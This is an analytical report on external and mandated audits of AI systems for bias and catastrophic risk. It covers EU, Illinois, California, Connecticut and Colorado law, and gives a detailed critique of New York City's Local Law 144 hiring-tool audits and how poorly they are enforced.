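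The argument has some merit when claimants can lie about the characteristic. Someone planning a fraud could read the British table and decide to report an illness. But the department had withheld the same kind of detail a year earlier and then published that figure itself, so it presumably judged the risk acceptable.

Secrecy also makes it hard to check how much fraud there is. The Swedish agency estimated that more than half of the money it wrongly paid in this benefit went to deliberate cheats. It had counted every application with two or more incorrect days as fraud, without investigating whether the parents meant to cheat. That rule classed nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraudulent, while a threshold of four days would have classed just over 6% that way.

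### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

Auditors who test private companies face legal risks that people making information requests don't. Most websites' terms of service ban fake accounts and automated data collection. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks these terms, or sue for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers, saying that the project violated users' privacy.

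Criminal law is a greater threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and for years it was unclear whether this covered breaking a website's terms. Wilson and Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, were among the academics who challenged the law so that they could test job sites for discrimination using fictitious profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal court held that merely breaking a site's terms in this way is not a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in another case the following year. Researchers in America are therefore fairly safe from prosecution for ordinary tests, but a company can still ban or sue them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as originally enacted, has no defence for research in the public interest.

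A safe harbour would protect auditors who follow agreed rules. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to commit to not suing people who do good-faith safety research and not suspending their accounts. To guard against people with bad intentions who claim to be researchers, the proposal would have an independent body, such as a university, vet participants and would require them to report flaws responsibly. Because the commitments are voluntary, companies could withdraw them.

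Raji proposed a legal solution in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). Certified auditors would have protection from retaliation and would get data through a regulator. Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission for this role, but it looks like a poor choice for bias audits now that it has given up disparate impact cases.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU has gone furthest in giving outsiders a right to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it creates two kinds of access. Researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can ask for data that is already public on the platform. "Vetted" researchers can also request internal data:

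1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, showing that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest, can protect the data and need it to study a systemic risk, such as a threat to fundamental rights.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides, and orders the platform to provide the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

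The detailed rules for vetted access took effect only on 29 October 2025. The first enforcement concerned researchers' access to public data. That October, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this data too hard for researchers to get. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no similar right, and they want one at least for high-risk systems. They also want journalists and non-profits to get the access that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act reserves for vetted researchers. A researcher auditing for bias could use Article 40 to study how LinkedIn ranks job candidates, because LinkedIn is a large enough platform, but not to study Sweden's welfare model or a hiring tool sold to employers. None of the Lighthouse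 investigations could have relied on it.

### Who can afford to audit from outside

A paired test of a language model needs little more than a list of names and an account, whereas the welfare investigations took years. Lighthouse spent two years on Rotterdam and three on Sweden, and had to pay for requests in countries such as Ireland. Amnesty International's study of Danish welfare algorithms ran from May 2022 to April 2024, according to the investigative journalism network GIJN. Only organisations with lawyers, data scientists and donors willing to wait for results can sustain such investigations, and they choose countries where they have staff and where the law gives them some chance of an answer.

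Outside the richest countries, dependence on others' equipment is a further obstacle. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI systems or the methods for testing them. Africans often supplied the data, languages and test questions while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing power and the rules of the evaluation. Projects that designed their own tests but didn't control the resources to run them achieved partial independence at most. The paper also cites a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power.

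In a 2025 international exercise, staff from Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tests on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of them running the models themselves. Singapore and Britain led the testing. Although such evaluations are not bias audits, a Kenyan group auditing a foreign company's hiring tool would probably be in a similar position. It could write CVs with Kikuyu and Luo names, which an American auditor might not think of, but the company or a donor could withdraw its access at any time.

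## Which systems the law requires to be audited

A company can shut out an outsider at any time, but not an auditor the law requires it to hire. Few laws require one. Of the laws in the table, only the EU's Digital Services Act and Illinois's SB 315 make companies pay for an outside audit every year, and neither applies to an ordinary hiring tool.

| Law | Who it covers | Trigger | Criterion | How often | Who sees the result |
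|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Very large online platforms and search engines | 45 million monthly users in the EU | The Act's duties for platforms | Every year | Regulators, and the public with redactions |
| AI Act (EU) | Providers of high-risk systems, most of which assess themselves | Putting the system on the market | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Before launch and after any substantial change | Regulators, if they ask |
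| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large developers of frontier models | Computing power used in training, and revenue | The state's safety rules and the developer's own framework | Every year from 2028 | The state and the public, both with redactions |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Companies that choose to have an audit | Their own choice | Depends on the audit | No rule | The audited company |
| Connecticut's pilot | Companies that choose to take part | Their own choice | Standards that the verifier proposes | The verifier decides | The state gets a yearly report from each verifier |

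### The yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the same platforms and search engines that have to share data with researchers. There are about two dozen, including Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each must pay an outside firm to check whether it has met the Act's duties, such as acting on reports of illegal content and assessing the "systemic risks" that its service creates. The verdict is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the platform has a month to set out what it will fix or justify doing something else. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information.

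Platforms choose their own auditors, although the Act limits conflicts of interest. An auditing firm can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters from 12 months before the audit until 12 months after it. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

The first reports appeared in November 2024, and a second round followed a year later. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits, and several platforms received a negative overall verdict. But the reports are least informative about the most serious problems, because some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Many of the duties are also vague. For example, a platform's measures against systemic risks must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Auditors often started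 from the platform's own benchmarks, so the same verdict can mean different things at two platforms.

It's hard to credit the audits with any enforcement so far. In December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, the European Commission opened the case that ended in X's €120 million fine.

These audits can cover bias, since the systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. LinkedIn's auditor should ask whether the company has considered how its ranking of job candidates affects different groups. But the Act doesn't prescribe a bias measure, so LinkedIn could get a positive verdict without publishing any selection rates.

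### The AI Act's self-assessments

The AI Act covers the hiring tool because its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, along with credit scoring, exam marking and decisions about welfare benefits. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a "conformity assessment", which checks it against the Act's requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The requirements on training data include examining it for possible biases.

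For most listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself, so it is a first-party audit. An outside assessor, called a notified body, is involved for two kinds of system. The first is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, if the provider hasn't fully followed official technical standards. The second is AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. The Act's preamble says it was appropriate to limit the role of outside certifiers "at least in an initial phase" because experience with them comes mainly from product safety.

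The provider of a hiring tool must register it in an EU database and sign a declaration that it complies, but doesn't have to publish the assessment. Regulators and public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can demand the documentation. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system discriminates, an equality body can ask the regulator to organise a test. This may be the Act's most useful power for bias audits, but it depends on somebody already suspecting a problem.

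None of this applies to hiring tools yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards weren't ready:

- For the listed uses, including hiring, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.
- For AI in regulated products, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

A tool already on the market by the first of these dates generally falls under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives vendors some reason to launch tools by that date and avoid significant design changes later.

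### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for such companies but did not require a yearly audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

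The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The company must publish a framework describing how it manages "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

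From January 1, 2028, the company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with these rules, including its own framework. Much of the audit therefore tests whether the company keeps its own promises. A company with a vague framework may pass more easily than one with a demanding framework.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company can require the auditor to read the material on the company's premises and can restrict note-taking.

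The company has to publish the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The copy it must send to the state is also redacted. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version on the same grounds. This is a serious weakness, because the state can't easily tell whether the company has removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

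The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. A fine under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

### Voluntary verification in California and Connecticut

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on September 9, 2026, but neither requires anyone to undergo an audit. One of them, SB 813, creates an official status for auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These organisations can assess any kind of AI system, so the vendor of a hiring tool could hire one.

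A vendor that volunteered for an audit would gain little in court. An early draft of SB 813 gave developers of certified systems a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, and a later draft presumed that they had taken reasonable care. The final version makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This gives vendors less reason to volunteer, but it also means that a lenient audit can't by itself defeat a claim from someone the system has harmed.

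The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without joining a public register. The term means an audit of the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Journalists and academics who test a system's outputs on their own account appear to fall outside it. The conflict-of-interest rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) are more specific than those in Illinois:

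- An auditor can't have financial, business or employment ties that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An ordinary fee is allowed.
- It can't audit a system or process that it helped to design or run.
- It can't assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited matter as the company's employee during the previous 12 months.
- The people doing the audit can't seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.

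An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version has no such restriction, so auditors can join it the day after the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the law's.

The auditor must give the company a report that lists any material gaps in the evidence or access. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are only a first step and that audit requirements are likely to follow.

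The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations for a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. Each applicant names the harms it wants to prevent, which can include injuries and privacy harms, and proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and how to measure it. An applicant could in principle choose discrimination by hiring tools. The department can withdraw its approval if a material flaw in the verifier's methods results in a verified model causing the kind of harm that the programme was meant to prevent.

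Companies that take part can use the verification as evidence when a private party sues them over injury or property damage, but not when the state takes action against them. They also can't use it if they acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction it required. The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, so there may be little to evaluate.

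### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring audits of AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues describe two proposals that were pending in October 2026, both concerned with catastrophic risk. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would have verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department assess very large developers every six months. The "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act", a discussion draft from June, also provides for audits twice a year. It would protect the auditors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws.

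The White House reached an accord with some of the largest AI companies on September 29, 2026, but it is not a statute. Under the accord, the companies would monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the response. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an auditing firm objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both honour it with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair, since even Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result.

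### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado repealed the most ambitious American law on everyday AI systems while rules on catastrophic risk were multiplying. Its 2024 AI Act covered hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions. It would have required companies that build or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies using these systems would also have had to assess each system's impact every year, but they would not have needed an outside auditor.

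Colorado's original AI law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it, and on April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14.

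Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes what remains as notice, record-keeping and human review. A rejected applicant may therefore learn that a tool influenced the decision and have a person review it, but neither step would reveal whether the tool rejects women more often than men.

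The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The state was still drafting the detailed rules in October. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules, while the US Chamber of Commerce wanted a delay of at least a year after the final version.

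### Whether catastrophic risk should come first

The newest audit requirements cover disasters that no AI model is yet known to have caused. Bias in everyday systems is mostly handled through self-assessment, notices and voluntary schemes. The main American exception is New York City, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools.

Politics probably explains part of the difference. Illinois's law affects a handful of rich companies, some of which already invite outside evaluators, while Colorado's would have affected thousands of employers, lenders and landlords. Bias rules have also become a partisan issue. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism, and federal agencies have been abandoning the disparate impact standard.

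There is also a serious argument for putting catastrophic risk first. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen describes SB 315 as a way to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". A court can compensate a rejected applicant years later, but nobody can reverse an epidemic. Discrimination was illegal before AI, whereas few laws dealt with a model that escapes its developer's control. So few companies train frontier models that auditing them all is feasible.

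Kalkar and colleagues reply that this focus puts the AI developers' own agenda ahead of harms that already happen and are far more common. If a hiring tool unfairly rejected 100,000 women, that would fall far short of Illinois's definition of a catastrophe, which counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage. Kalkar and colleagues would make the need for an audit depend on how an organisation uses a model. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening might warrant an independent assessment. This is a good example because a law based only on computing power and revenue can't distinguish between the two uses.

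The EEOC no longer investigates disparate impact, so an audit may be the only way for applicants to find out how a tool treated other people. This weakens the objection that discrimination is already illegal.

Auditors are also better equipped to measure bias than the risks of frontier models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are still notoriously difficult to build, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. These problems are bigger for a frontier model than for a hiring tool, so American states are starting to require outside audits where the methods are least settled. The possible harm from frontier models is large enough to justify auditing them anyway, but there is reason to expect less from the first reports.

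Catastrophic risks are severe enough to deal with urgently, but that doesn't justify neglecting bias audits. A state could require both kinds of audit, since they mostly need different people and a bias audit is much cheaper.

### Whether state rules fragment the standards

Businesses object that each state is writing its own rules. Levi and colleagues call the result an emerging "patchwork". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of Colorado's draft rules differ unnecessarily from similar state and federal rules, and that the state hasn't estimated what compliance would cost. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that even Newsom wants national regulation.

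The objection is weak so far for frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only Illinois requires a yearly audit, so a developer has to arrange one audit, not three. The newer laws also include provisions to limit duplication. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule if that rule includes equivalent outside audits. California's agency must let companies reuse suitable existing audits where practicable, and Connecticut's evaluation must recommend ways for states to recognise each other's schemes.

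The objection is stronger for everyday systems. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the thresholds for who has to comply as vastly different. An employer that recruits in both states has to work out separately whether each set of rules applies. If every state also required a bias audit with its own groups and formula, a vendor might have to publish several impact ratios for the same tool, and applicants would struggle to compare them.

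States could end the inconsistency between their audit rules, while keeping the duty to audit, by agreeing on which groups to compare and how to calculate the rates. Each state could still decide which employers to cover. A federal law that overrode state rules and required audits only for catastrophic risk would also end the inconsistency, but rejected applicants could lose what protection the states now give them.

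## What New York City's published bias audits disclosed

New York City has required independent bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and was the first jurisdiction to require them for commercial systems. The law, Local Law 144, relies almost entirely on disclosure. Employers must publish how their tools treat men, women and racial groups, but can keep using the tools regardless of the results.

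### Which tools the law covers

The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) spent more than a year drafting the detailed rules. Under City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and those rules, a tool counts if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses machine learning, statistics or AI to make a prediction or classification, and a computer at least partly chose the inputs and their weights.
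2. Its output is simple, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation.
3. The employer uses it to screen people who have applied for a particular job in the city, or employees up for promotion. Searching a database for people to approach doesn't count.
4. The employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

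The last condition depends on how the employer uses the software. An employer that invites everyone who scores 70 or more needs an audit, but another employer could use the same tool without one if it gave the score and a recruiter's rating equal weight.

People involved in the drafting told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues that vendors and large employers lobbied for this narrow definition (*Auditing Work*, 2024). The researchers add that the first condition excludes tools whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

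### What the auditor calculates

An employer can't use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool. During the audit, they can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't keep a list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit that its customers rely on.

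The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor collects records of how the tool treated real applicants. If there are too few for a "statistically significant" audit, which the city leaves the auditor to define, the auditor can use test data instead.
2. For each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the selection or scoring rate.
3. From these rates, the auditor calculates the impact ratios, 23 of them in a full audit.
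4. The auditor counts the applicants whose sex or race is unknown and leaves them out of the calculations. The city doesn't allow auditors to infer these facts from names or addresses.
5. The auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but has to explain why.

An example in the city's rules shows why an auditor might want to omit a ratio. Of 2,571 applicants, 17 are Native American women, and the tool selects seven of them. Their selection rate is 41.2%, compared with 52.2% for white men, so their impact ratio is 0.79. If the tool selected one more, the ratio would be 0.90.

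Readers can still calculate the omitted ratio, because the summary must give the group's size and selection rate. For the same reason, the rule does little to protect the privacy of people in very small groups.

### What the employer publishes

The employer has to post a summary of the audit on the careers section of its website, or link to one. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, the number of applicants whose group is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer has to notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, though a general notice on its website is enough. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

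Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The city's guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. One example in the rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this figure would have met its duty under the law.

An employer that skips the audit, the summary or the notice faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so a year without an audit could lead to fines of up to about $547,500.

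The law's supporters expected applicants to avoid employers that published bad figures, which would push those employers towards fairer tools. This can work only if applicants can find the figures.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find employers' published bias audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed employers to ask what the students had missed.

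| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The 5% of sampled employers that posted an audit is probably higher than the share among employers generally, because the researchers deliberately included some employers they knew had published one in the list they sampled from. The sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, restaurants or warehouses.

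The students often gave up after clicking through 17 pages looking for a notice or 19 looking for an audit. Employers put the notices and audits in footers, drop-down menus and FAQs, among privacy policies and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audit reports actually were. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

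### Null compliance

It's tempting to conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law, but nobody outside them can tell. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": an outsider finds no audit and can't distinguish a violation from an employer that the law doesn't cover. They list seven possible explanations, which have different legal consequences:

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is it a violation? |
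|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done but is withholding the results | Yes, if it is still using the tool |
| It sent the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
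| It posted the documents where few people would look | Probably, since the rules require a conspicuous place |

The employers' replies show that much depends on their own interpretation of the law. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two sent audits the students had missed. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

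An employer can have a rational reason to withhold its audit results. A rejected applicant could use a published impact ratio of 0.6 in a lawsuit, and the lawsuit may cost the employer far more than the city's fines.

### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, with each audit covering one tool used for one type of job. The reports came from 31 employers and vendors and 11 known auditors. They covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage applications. Some of that software makes no decisions about applicants, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

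In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, but that figure counts individual ratios, while the 53% counts audits. Each audit contained up to 23 ratios, so even if a small share of all ratios are low, a large share of audits can have at least one.

Ratios can fall below 0.8 by chance, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. Even if a tool selects half of every group in the long run, at least one ratio will fall below 0.8 more often than not when the groups are the size of those in the city's first example and the auditor reports every ratio. The formula makes this more likely because it compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, which is often a small group that happened to do well. An auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* similarly complained that picking the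 comparison group after seeing the data undermines the statistics.

The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern, which would be expected if many of the low ratios arose by chance.

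Auditors applied the formula inconsistently. It divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, mostly because the auditor had compared groups with one that wasn't the most selected. For two tools that detect cheating in tests, "selection" meant that the tool had flagged the applicant, so a high rate was unfavorable. Gerchick and colleagues excluded these two from their analysis of the ratios, but a job seeker could easily misread the two tools' ratios.

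Later audits were also hard to compare with earlier ones. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024. Some employers erased the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Most audits did not give the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires that date.

### Invented applicants and borrowed ones

About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores will be about equal for every group whatever the tool does, so the resulting ratios don't measure the tool's bias. Another audit used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group. The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from.

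Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but not necessarily the employer's own. An employer can rely on data pooled from several companies if it contributed some itself or has never used the tool before. The companies don't need to be hiring for similar jobs. Pooling can hide disparities that run in opposite directions at different employers, and readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

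Gerchick and colleagues found what they call "silent duplicates", results that appear more than once without explanation. The airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington posted audits of HireVue's tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rules allow this if each company met the conditions for pooling data. But someone applying to JetBlue would reasonably assume that an audit on its website describes JetBlue's applicants.

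### How far missing data could move a ratio

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could affect the audits' results.

Suppose the tool assessed *a* known members of a group and selected *s* of them, and that *x* other applicants gave no information. The group's true selection rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if all *x* belong to it and the tool selected every one. The rate must therefore lie within these limits:

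s ÷ (a + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives limits for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose the tool selected 50 of a group's 100 known members, 40 other applicants' group is unknown, and the most selected group has a rate of 55%. The published impact ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.55, or 0.91, which is above four-fifths. But if all 40 unknown applicants belong to the first group, its selection rate could be as low as 50 ÷ 140, or 35.7%, if none of them were selected, and as high as 90 ÷ 140, or 64.3%, if all of them were. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.65, which fails the four-fifths rule, to 1.17, which would mean this group was selected at a higher rate than the one listed as most selected.

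When the researchers applied this method to the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The method makes the extreme assumption that every unknown applicant belongs to the group being examined and that the tool rejected them all, which can't be true of several groups at once. The 70% therefore shows how little the audits rule out, not how many tools are likely to fail.

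Gerchick and colleagues also tried assuming that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. The share of ratios that could be below 0.8 then fell to 28%. This may be too optimistic, because people who decline to state their race probably differ from people who do. The researchers themselves doubted that the proportions would match, based on previous research on how employers collect such data.

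An auditor could narrow the limits without learning anyone's race, by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. The law doesn't require this, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend it. If the tool selected 18 of the 40 and rejected 22, the worst case is that only the 22 rejected applicants belong to the group, and the best case is that only the 18 selected ones do:

| What the auditor knows or assumes about the 40 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
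|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| The tool selected 18 of them | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| A quarter of them belong to the group | 0.83 | 0.99 |

One extra number, which every employer already has, would remove more than 40% of the uncertainty in this example. The remaining range does not include sampling error, which would widen it.

### What the auditors said

In the second half of 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, many of whom carried out these audits or helped companies prepare for them. The interviewees described things that a published table of ratios can't show, though their accounts can't establish how common a problem was.

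The auditors had the most trouble getting data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and doesn't have to hand them over. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what the audit needed. Others ran into non-disclosure agreements between the employer and the vendor.

The rules give little guidance on which records to use. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would give "stellar results". Recalculating the ratios wouldn't expose this, because the arithmetic would be correct.

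Some of the demographic data was also doubtful. Auditors said that others in the field often inferred race and sex from names, despite the ban on doing so. One auditor described a client with no data on gender who assumed that half of the applicants were women, because half of the population is. Another had clients who believed bias was impossible because they collected no data on ethnicity or gender.

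The interviewees disagreed about what independence required. Some also sold their clients advice on fixing problems, while others thought an auditor should only assess. For some early audits, another department of the same employer did the work and considered itself independent, which seems to conflict with the rule against auditors who work for the employer.

Still, most of the auditors thought the law was well intended, and some saw benefits that the ratios don't measure. One said the audit gave clients a single document describing their system, which let staff outside the technical team take part in decisions about it.

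### The state checks the city's enforcement

The DCWP normally licenses businesses and handles complaints from consumers and workers. Its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. The department took an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025).

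The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply with the law. The city asks people who complain for the tool's name and type, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that the employer used a tool.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing its work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the reviewers made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

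The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's reviewers examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had not followed its own procedures for such checks or consulted the city's technology office.

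All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how poorly the city checked employers that had at least tried to comply. It does not cover the much larger number that had published no audit.

### What the city has changed

The department accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to:

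- explain more clearly how to complain, train its staff and track each complaint
- consult the technology office and review audits more thoroughly
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year
- interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate

It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate all the possible violations the state had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But because of null compliance, such evidence would be hard to see even if most employers were breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits and would benefit. DCI also did all the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found silent duplicates.

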